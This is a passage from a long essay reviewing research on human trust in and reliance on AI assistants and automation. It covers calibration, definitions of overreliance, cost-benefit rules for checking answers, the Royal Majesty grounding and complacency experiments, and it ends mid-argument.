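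Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, suggest two reasons why the plant studies had different results from later ones. Lee and Moray's operators worked over several days, whereas most participants in later studies had little experience with the system. Many later studies also put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which may have left them little freedom to treat each aid separately. The second explanation can't be complete, since people in the four-gauge experiment had only one task and distrust still spread.

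### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to using an assistant. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. For half the students, one voice served the whole house, and for the others each room had a voice of its own. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. During the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60 per cent of the time, while the other rooms remained perfect. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage:

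| | One voice, before the fault | One voice, after | Four voices, before the fault | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average of the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only in the living room. With one voice, trust changed in every room, but it rose in the rooms other than the living room. The researchers interpret the four-voice result as component-specific trust and the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because in the one-voice case a fault in one room affected how people saw the others.

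Yet the students who heard one voice ended up with the better match. The other rooms worked perfectly, so the rise in this group's trust from 46 to 65 brought it closer to competence, while the four-voice group stayed at 42. The one-voice group also rated good rooms 44 points above bad ones, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group and a true difference of 40. These comparisons treat the ratings as percentages, although students were asked only how far they trusted each aid. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the one-voice group may have been calibrating its trust, but they think a spreading effect is more likely. Either way, more specific trust is not always better calibrated.

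The voices had less effect on behaviour. After the fault, students used the living-room automation less and the other rooms' automation more, and the number of voices made no statistically significant difference to this pattern. The task was also easy and mistakes had no consequences, so students were free to experiment.

An assistant usually answers questions about code, tax and poetry in much the same manner, so its tone doesn't show where one ability ends and another begins. A company could give each subject its own name and voice. That might stop a failure in one subject from affecting trust in the others, but it wouldn't show users how good the assistant is at each subject.

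### Guessing one ability from another

Nobody can test an assistant on everything, so users have to guess how it will do on one task from how it did on another. We do this with people all the time. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly multiply fractions, though they may know nothing about Japanese literature.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this habit of inference the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from mathematics to law.

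For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one changed nobody's mind about how it would do on the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what people think of a model's arithmetic. The changes that did occur were fairly regular. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict which pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. The small model also predicted that people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

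These habits can mislead people when a model's abilities do not cluster as a person's do. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2, a 2023 model. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in one football puzzle, then failed another with almost the same wording. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

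A more capable model can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users of the weaker model soon learn to use it only for arithmetic, which it does reliably. Users of the stronger model see it solve hard problems, assume it can do all mathematics, and get wrong answers whenever they ask about single-variable calculus.

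There is only weak evidence from real models that the better ones mislead people more. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations fitted their answers. GPT-4 scored best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. For users who needed to be 99 per cent sure, it scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best, at 0.392. That gap is only about one percentage point, and the expectations were predicted by a separate small model rather than collected directly from people. With so strict a standard, the score is close to the average doubt people have about questions the model will get wrong. The scores therefore imply that people would give those wrong answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model they were using. This suggests that seeing one answer was a poor guide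 to any of the eight models' mistakes.

### The uneven models of 2023

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested how AI's uneven ability affects experienced professionals. They use "jagged frontier" to mean a boundary between what AI can and cannot do that doesn't match what people find easy or hard. Although the paper came out in 2026, the experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, a much older generation of AI.

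The participants were 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a new shoe, doing tasks from thinking of ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do such work well. Consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks, worked about a quarter faster and produced better answers.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent for those who also received an overview of how to use it effectively.

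Both assignments resembled the consultants' normal work, and the researchers had designed them to be similarly complex. The consultants therefore could not tell from a task's difficulty or familiarity where GPT-4 would fail. But the researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong without careful guidance, so the experiment shows that professionals can rely on an assistant when it is wrong, but does not measure how often they do. It also does not establish that too much trust was the reason, since some consultants may have relied on GPT-4 to save time.

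In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty low enough that users could stop worrying about mistakes. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and rated each question by how hard people would expect it to be.

Models generally made more mistakes on harder questions, so human intuition about difficulty was of some use. But models were seldom reliable even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It showed no clear improvement on easy questions, although it got almost all of the easy science questions right. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeded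 when the user typed the same sum with a plus sign.

Earlier models were so bad at addition that nobody used them for it. People's low trust matched the models' low competence. When a model usually adds correctly, people are tempted to use it as a calculator, so its occasional failures do more harm.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the mistakes still did not match what people consider difficult. Those systems date from 2024, and because the examples were hand-picked, they cannot show how common such mistakes are.

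These results cannot establish how uneven the competence of 2026 models is. Current assistants are far more capable, and many of those failures have probably disappeared, but a higher average does not by itself make competence more even. Suppose a new version of the example assistant answers 99 per cent of coding questions and 85 per cent of tax questions correctly. It now makes 16 mistakes in 200 answers instead of 40, but 15 of the 16 are about tax. A user who trusts every answer at 92 per cent is perfectly calibrated on average but still has an AUC of 0.5.

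### When the model changes

Temporal specificity matters because model updates can make even accurate knowledge of an assistant's weaknesses outdated. Trust will probably lag behind the change, as it did after faults and repairs in the simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and See argue that such a delay can make reliance unstable.

Lee and See also cite evidence that first impressions persist. When an automated system started out unreliable and then improved, people trusted and used it less than its later performance justified.

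An update can also make an assistant better at one task and worse at another. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent on coding questions and rises from 65 to 70 per cent on tax. The average is still 80 per cent, so a user who trusts every answer at 80 per cent still has a calibration error of zero. A user who had matched their trust to the old accuracy on each subject now has an error of 0.05, and their AUC has fallen from 0.73 to 0.66. Their knowledge is out of date but still more useful than the average, because tax answers are still less accurate and so more in need of checking. A larger change could make coding the less accurate subject.

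Users would have trouble noticing a change of this size. Coding mistakes have doubled, but over twenty questions that means about two mistakes instead of one, which could easily be bad luck. The company can detect the difference much more easily because it can run thousands of test questions before and after an update.

Temporal specificity also covers changes in conditions while the model stays the same. An assistant may give this year's tax rates when it can search the web, but last year's when the search tool is off. Users can adjust before anything goes wrong if they can see whether the tool is on and know why it matters. After an unannounced model update, they have no such sign and may learn of the change only from the mistakes they catch.

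## When relying on a machine is the right choice

Someone whose trust exactly matches an assistant's competence still has to decide whether to use its next answer as it is, check it first, or ignore it and do the work themselves. Researchers call a good decision of this kind appropriate reliance. Many judge the decision by how it turned out, while others judge it by what the user could have known at the time.

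### Judging by how it turned out

The most common definition of appropriate reliance is that users accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Some definitions mix this standard with another. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) first say that people should rely on a system in situations where it is more accurate than humans, then add that ideally they would not rely on it "whenever it is wrong". Users can often know that a system is good at a kind of task, but it is much harder for them to know when it is wrong in a particular case.

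To measure reliance case by case, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates. Both use the before-and-after answers of the judge-advisor design:

relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user started out wrong and got right advice

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user started out right and got wrong advice

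Suppose an insurance clerk has to say, yes or no, whether a policy covers each of 100 claims. The clerk answers alone, sees an assistant's answer and then decides:

| Clerk's first answer | Assistant's answer | Number of claims | Clerk's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The clerk's relative AI reliance is 16 ÷ 30, or 0.53, and their relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. A perfect score would be 1 on both.

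Neither rate uses the 60 claims on which the clerk and the assistant agreed from the start, because agreement alone does not show whether the advice had any effect. The clerk accepted wrong advice on 14 claims out of 20, but had already made the same mistake alone on ten of those. The advice led the clerk to give up a right answer on only four. A researcher who had not recorded the clerk's first answers would see only the total of 14.

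Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026, ten used the common definition, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the final decision. The three approaches use different names for the same event. A person who starts out wrong and switches to correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" in the first, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. So two studies that both report a rate of overreliance may have counted different things.

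Even the threshold for overreliance is in doubt. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three criteria in use. Users may count as overrelying if they accept advice more often than it is right, accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or abandon right answers because of advice more often than wrong ones. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time overrelies by the first criterion but not by the other two.

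Trying to satisfy the first criterion could make that user worse off. Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no and the user rejects 5 per cent of the answers at random, so that their acceptance rate matches the system's 95 per cent accuracy. They will then be right 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of the time, instead of the 95 per cent they would get by accepting every answer.

People can also score higher under the common definition without judging advice any better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised participants' appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study found no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40 per cent without. When advice is right more often than not,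 people can raise their score just by following it more.

### What the user could have known

Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 199 people, who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right about 86 per cent of reviews overall, but the researchers picked reviews for the study so that it was wrong about half of them, to collect enough cases of wrong advice. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. People who saw the advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of about 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.72, which the researchers read as serious underreliance.

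It is hard to tell from the switching rates whether participants switched too seldom, because that depends on what they had reason to believe about the AI. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, and participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time without it. A participant who knew this would have ignored the AI, while one who knew only the 86 per cent figure would have followed it nearly every time.

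The same problem arises in von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease, using two AI models in turn. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease. About 90 per cent of the other's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers chose 60 cases for each model so that both were right exactly half the time:

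| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Model with balanced training | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Model with mostly dengue cases | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The two models' advice was equally accurate but led to very different scores, because the models made errors in different places. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias of the model with lopsided errors and stopped taking its advice even when it was right.

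Participants may have been reasonable to doubt the dengue diagnoses. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. A low base rate (how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence) is a good reason to doubt a diagnosis based on vague symptoms. But whenever the fictitious patient really did have dengue, this doubt lowered participants' relative AI reliance.

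The study also treated frequent dengue diagnoses as a sign that people were neglecting base rates. A participant who switched to a correct diagnosis of dengue therefore both improved their reliance score and added to the evidence of this bias.

### When a check is worth its cost

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a different standard. It compares each option's expected loss, meaning the average loss if the same situation came up many times.

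Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right. If the user accepts it unchecked, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. If a check always finds an error in time to put it right, the only cost is that of the check. So the user should check when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose the probability *p* that the machine's answer is correct is 0.95, and a check takes 5 minutes. If an error would take 60 minutes to sort out, accepting the answer unchecked loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average. This is less than the check takes, so the user should accept the answer. If an error would take 600 minutes to sort out, the average loss is 30 minutes, and the user should check. The two options are equal when an error would take 100 minutes.

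Most checks miss something. If a check catches only a share *d* of errors, the user should check when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × cost of an error > cost of checking

If an error wastes 600 minutes and occurs 5% of the time, a 10-minute check that catches half of all errors saves 15 minutes on average, a net gain of 5. A 10-minute check that catches only a tenth of errors saves 3 minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing. Asking the same assistant "are you sure?" may catch similarly few errors, since whatever caused the mistake may also make the assistant defend it.

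The user can also do the job alone. Suppose this takes 40 minutes and the user, an expert, gets it right 99.8 per cent of the time. Suppose too that the 5-minute check catches 80 per cent of the assistant's errors. The expected costs in minutes are:

| Cost of an error | Accept unchecked | Check | Work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | **3** | 5.6 | 40.1 |
| 600 | 30 | **11** | 41.2 |
| 6,000 | 300 | 65 | **52** |

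The best option changes twice across the rows, although the assistant's accuracy stays the same. A novice who gets the job right 90 per cent of the time should never work alone here, because they would be slower than the assistant and make more mistakes.

Users have to consider the harm an error could do to other people as well as to themselves. A nurse who accepts a dose unchecked saves time, but the patient suffers if the dose is wrong. Users also have to consider the probability of error in the particular answer, taken as a whole. If a page of advice contains ten separate claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90 per cent. The user need not check every claim. The claims most worth checking are doubtful, harmful if wrong and quick to look up.

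### The user who accepts everything

The two standards conflict over the user who accepts every answer from a 95 per cent reliable assistant when errors cost an hour. Each step in the following argument looks reasonable:

1. The assistant gets 95 per cent of this user's questions right.
2. Nothing about an answer reveals whether it is one of the wrong ones.
3. A check takes 5 minutes and an error costs 60, so accepting every answer unchecked is the best choice.
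4. Anyone who accepts a wrong answer overrelies.
5. Overreliance is a mistake that the user should have avoided.

According to the first three steps, the user always chooses correctly, but according to the last two, the user makes a mistake whenever the assistant does.

One can argue that accepting a wrong answer is not always overreliance. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home because the forecast gives a 5 per cent chance of rain may get wet, but they did not misuse the forecast.

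Overreliance can also be defined without blaming the user. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) treats it as a count of the errors that got through, and proves that this count can stay above zero even for a user who knows the system's exact odds and always picks the best action. Suppose an assistant's answers are right 80 per cent of the time, partly right 10 per cent and wrong 10 per cent, and that accepting them unchecked is the best option. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, the user's overreliance is 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15.

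Biswas judges the choice itself by regret, the difference in expected value between what the user did and the best thing they could have done. Regret and overreliance can rank situations in opposite orders. In a simulation of 400 users who could work alone, accept an answer or verify it, overreliance on hard tasks was higher with a poor AI than with a good one (0.28 against 0.12), but regret was higher with the good AI (0.44 against 0.17). The users of the poor AI accepted more errors, but they could not have done much better alone. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how real people behave, but they show that users can accept few errors and still choose poorly.

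A defender of the common definition might instead deny that wrong answers look just like right ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could spot, from random errors, which don't. They accept that if all errors were random, people should always follow whichever is better on average, their own judgement or the machine's, but they designed their measure for tasks in which many errors are systematic. One example is the assistant that is right on 95 per cent of coding questions and 65 per cent of tax questions. If a check still takes 5 minutes and an error still wastes 60, accepting a tax answer loses 0.35 × 60 = 21 minutes on average, so the user should check tax answers and accept coding ones. A user who accepts both makes an avoidable mistake.

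The user also has to know that the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time. If an update lowers this to 85 per cent, an unchecked answer loses the user an average of 9 minutes and checking becomes worthwhile, but a user who never checks may not notice the change. Occasional checks can therefore be useful beyond catching individual errors, because they can reveal a drop in accuracy.

I think the decision-theoretic standard is the right one for judging a user, because nobody can act on information they don't have. Counts of accepted errors are still needed for other purposes. For example, a hospital has to know how many wrong doses reach its patients, whoever is to blame. But it would be unfair to discipline a nurse based on that count without asking what the nurse could have noticed in the time available.

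### How often to look

Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments with Lee, made a similar argument about people who monitor automatic systems. An operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once, so the best strategy is to look only rarely at one that almost never fails, even though the operator will sometimes miss a failure. Moray concluded that a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

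A simple model shows how rare the best rate can be. Suppose an operator looks at a machine at regular intervals. Looking less often saves effort, but a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The total cost is lowest when

interval = √(2 × cost of a look ÷ (faults per hour × cost per hour of an unnoticed fault))

If checking a machine takes 1 minute, a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and each hour that it goes unnoticed adds 20 minutes of work, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 1 ÷ (0.001 × 20)) = 10 hours. An operator who follows this schedule will take 5 hours on average to notice a fault, and sometimes nearly 10. This may look like neglect to an investigator who sees only the fault. But checking every hour would take about five times as much time overall, counting both the checks and the extra work caused by faults.

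The best interval grows more slowly than reliability. If the machine failed once in 10 hours, the best interval would be 1 hour. Making the machine a hundred times more reliable would lengthen the interval only tenfold, to 10 hours.

The model assumes that the operator knows the failure rate and that the rate stays constant. Neither assumption is safe for an assistant, so a user who has stopped checking routine answers still has reason to test a few occasionally, especially after an update.

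### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Researchers can also use decision theory to find where a group of users goes wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as how often a person follows the machine when the two disagree. They separate the loss caused by following the machine too often or too seldom overall from the loss caused by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

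The insurance clerk disagreed with the assistant on 40 claims and followed it on 20 of them. Suppose 30 of the disagreements were about the wording of the policy, where the assistant was right 27 times. The other ten turned on the customer's history, and there it was right only three times. Anyone who knew this would follow the assistant on wording and the clerk on history:

| Way of deciding | Right answers out of 100 |
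|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 60 |
| Assistant alone | 80 |
| Assistant on wording, clerk on history | 84 |
| Best result if the clerk follows the assistant in only 20 disagreements | 76 |
| What the clerk achieved | 72 |

The clerk fell 12 short of the best result. They lost 8 by following the assistant in only 20 disagreements when they should have followed it in 30, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lost the other 4 by picking the wrong 20, which is discrimination loss. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gain available from combining the clerk's and the assistant's judgments, here 84 − 80 = 4.

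The two losses need different remedies. Telling the clerk that the assistant is right four times in five might lead them to follow it more often, but would not help them see that the assistant is weak on customer history.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was best, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little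 by combining their own judgment with the AI's. Guo and colleagues concluded that this second experiment was poorly designed for finding out whether people and AI can do better together.

When each question is different, nobody can work out from a limited set of answers how well an ideal user would have done. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that this ideal user could learn everything in the data, including which answer to each question was right. This gives the ideal user the benefit of hindsight, so it probably exaggerates how much better real people could have done. They report that their conclusions held when they used a more cautious estimate.

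### When the machine is better on average

Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely on AI appropriately overall when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Few pairs manage this. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

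The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If the person was, the pair beat both by 0.46. If the AI was, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

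In over 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to reject the AI's answer.

Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, including language-model assistants. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and as of October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 when the eight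 most unusual experiments are removed. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably much weaker than those people use now.

If the machine is better on average than the user, and the user can't tell when it is wrong, the decision-theoretic standard implies that the user should accept all of its advice. The user will then do exactly as well as the machine, and so will fail Schemmer and colleagues' overall test of appropriate reliance, which requires the user and machine together to do strictly better than either alone. That test seems too demanding, because the two can do better together only if the user knows something the machine doesn't or can recognise some of its errors.

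A person may still be needed even when relying on the machine is the right choice. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and that their conclusions cover only the kinds of performance that researchers measured. A machine that performs well on average can also, in rare cases, make a disastrous error that any person would catch. Someone who is there to catch such errors has a different job from someone who reconsiders every answer, and may do it better by overruling the machine only when something is plainly wrong.

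Another option is to divide the work in advance. In the clerk's office, sending every question of wording to the assistant and every question of history to the clerk would produce the best result, 84, and the clerk would not have to decide each time whether to trust the assistant. The 2026 analysis found better joint results in experiments that divided the work in some way. This fits the clerk's case, but it is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Somebody still has to find out which questions each handles better, and check again when the assistant changes.

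### Requests with no right answer

All these measures need a right answer to compare with, which many requests to an assistant don't have. Users can also accept only part of what they get, such as by keeping the outline of a speech but rewriting every sentence, or by rejecting a recommendation but adopting the reasoning behind it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at what happens to the user instead. Under their proposal, someone relies appropriately if they use the assistant and get the outcome they wanted, and overrelies if they use it and don't get that outcome. Someone underrelies if they don't use the assistant and fail when they would have succeeded with it. For advice and plans, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

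This proposal would extend the study of reliance to much of what people do with assistants, but it still judges reliance in hindsight. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a job, checks its reasoning with two people in the trade, and accepts. Six months later the firm goes bankrupt for reasons that nobody outside it could have known. Under this proposal, she overrelied on the assistant. If she had accepted without checking and the firm had done well, her reliance would have counted as appropriate.

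## Overreliance, complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. A night guard who stops watching the camera screens because the alarm has always caught intruders is complacent. Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. An example is a guard who sees someone climbing the fence on the screens but does nothing because the alarm is silent.

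Researchers also distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong output. Both guards make errors of omission. If the system wrongly identified a cleaner as an intruder and a guard called the police without checking the cleaner's badge, that would be an error of commission. An error of omission alone does not show whether the person failed to look, or looked but gave the machine's output too much weight.

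Judging either failure fairly requires knowing what evidence the person had. The official inquiry into the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* established in unusual detail what evidence the crew had.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next night, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, in clear weather and calm seas. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the ship's wrong course to a loose cable.

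An autopilot was steering the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver and correcting for wind and current. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and so does not allow for drift. It chirped for one second, then showed two small abbreviations, "SOL" and "DR", for the rest of the voyage. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot kept following the estimated position while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a mile an hour.

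The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. The alarm could detect bad position data while the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, both positions were wrong but agreed almost exactly.

The officers had other evidence:

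| Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS display | The officers read coordinates from this display every hour and did not notice the letters. |
| A second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and was working | The officers treated it as a backup. |
| A depth sounder with an alarm | The alarm was at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. |
| The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took an object on the radar for the buoy without seeing it. |
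| The next buoy | The second officer never saw it, but told the ship's master otherwise. |
| Lookouts' reports of lights, then of blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action. |

The chief officer testified to comparing the two receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart. If the ship had been drifting off its track at a steady half-mile an hour, it would by then have been some 14 miles off. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking.

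Missing the letters on the GPS display was a failure of monitoring. Moray's point that an operator may be right to look rarely is a weak defence here, because the officers already looked at the display every hour. Reading two more abbreviations would have taken almost no effort, and they testified that they knew what the letters meant. The hourly plotting only copied the GPS position onto paper, so it did not check the automation, although it looked as if it did. When the master came to the bridge and inspected the chart, the ship appeared to be on its track.

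Automation bias explains more of what happened that evening. The chief officer expected the entrance buoy, and an object appeared on the radar at about the right time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun hid it from view, but the electronic map showed the ship on course, so the chief officer saw no need to confirm what it was. Many people might have made the same mistake, because the coincidence was remarkable.

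The second officer had stronger warnings. The next buoy did not appear, and the officer later explained that they had "checked the GPS" and were "on track". The lookouts then reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. The officer did not have to look for this evidence, but gave it less weight than the map. Switching the radar from its 6-mile range to its 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket.

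### Why the officers did not look

The NTSB suggested several reasons. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers may have thought they no longer needed a second source of position. The map was detailed and convincing. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm, and the officers had come to wait for that alarm instead of reading the receiver's own display. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry for when people start to use a backup warning as their main source of information.

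The equipment also made the failure hard to notice. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so an officer on watch probably could not hear its one-second chirp. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had three weeks of on-the-job training, probably with very little practice at handling malfunctions.

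Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make errors of omission, and so lead to the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. The *Royal Majesty* case partly supports this argument. The NTSB's finding of probable cause listed the officers' overreliance, but also the cruise line's poor training and deficiencies in the system's design. Telling the officers to be more careful would not have enabled the alarm to detect the fault. However, the system's flaws do not excuse the second officer's response to the lookouts.

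### Experiments on monitoring

Investigators know how an accident ended, so the clues that operators missed stand out to them. Experiments avoid this problem by showing many people the same system faults and counting how many they notice.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

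After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. People could therefore do the task, but they seem to have shifted their attention to other work when the routine behaved predictably. This describes the *Royal Majesty*'s officers better than simple laziness does, though the officers had long quiet hours and the participants were busy throughout.

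The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and its main finding is about predictability. An operator can become complacent about a machine that always misses the same share of faults, even if that share is large. The constant group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor, so the result does not show that people monitor reliable machines badly and unreliable machines well, although it is sometimes read that way.

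In a later experiment, Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) tested whether a period of manual work would help people notice automation failures. Participants again did several tasks at once, over three half-hour sessions, while automation handled the engine instruments. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the instruments for ten minutes, in one group on a fixed schedule and in another depending on how well each person had been monitoring. Every group noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both of these groups noticed significantly more.

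Doing the task by hand may have reminded people what normal readings looked like, or it may simply have made the engine instruments seem important again. A warning message might make the instruments seem important without reminding people what normal readings look like. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it cannot show whether navigating by hand would make an officer more alert several days later.

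Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias more directly. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they gave 80 student volunteers a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computerised aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who used only the flight instruments. The extra source of information made performance worse, presumably because the students who had it stopped checking it against the instruments.

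Pilots might do better than students in a basic simulator, who had no professional habit of cross-checking and no lives to protect. But experience and responsibility evidently did not prevent automation bias in the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who had spent between 8 and 32 years at sea. The NTSB drew on Mosier and Skitka's research to explain their conduct.

### Do more reliable machines make things worse?

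If people stop watching a machine that seldom fails, making it more reliable may make its remaining failures more dangerous. An operator who sees a fault every day expects faults and knows how to handle them, but after three years without one, the same operator may not recognise the next fault and may have forgotten how to do the job by hand.

This does not mean that total harm will rise. If every missed failure does the same amount of harm, what matters is their number:

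missed failures = number of failures × share that the operator misses

Suppose a machine fails 50 times a year and its operator misses 20 per cent of the failures, which is 10. Three possible improvements have very different results:

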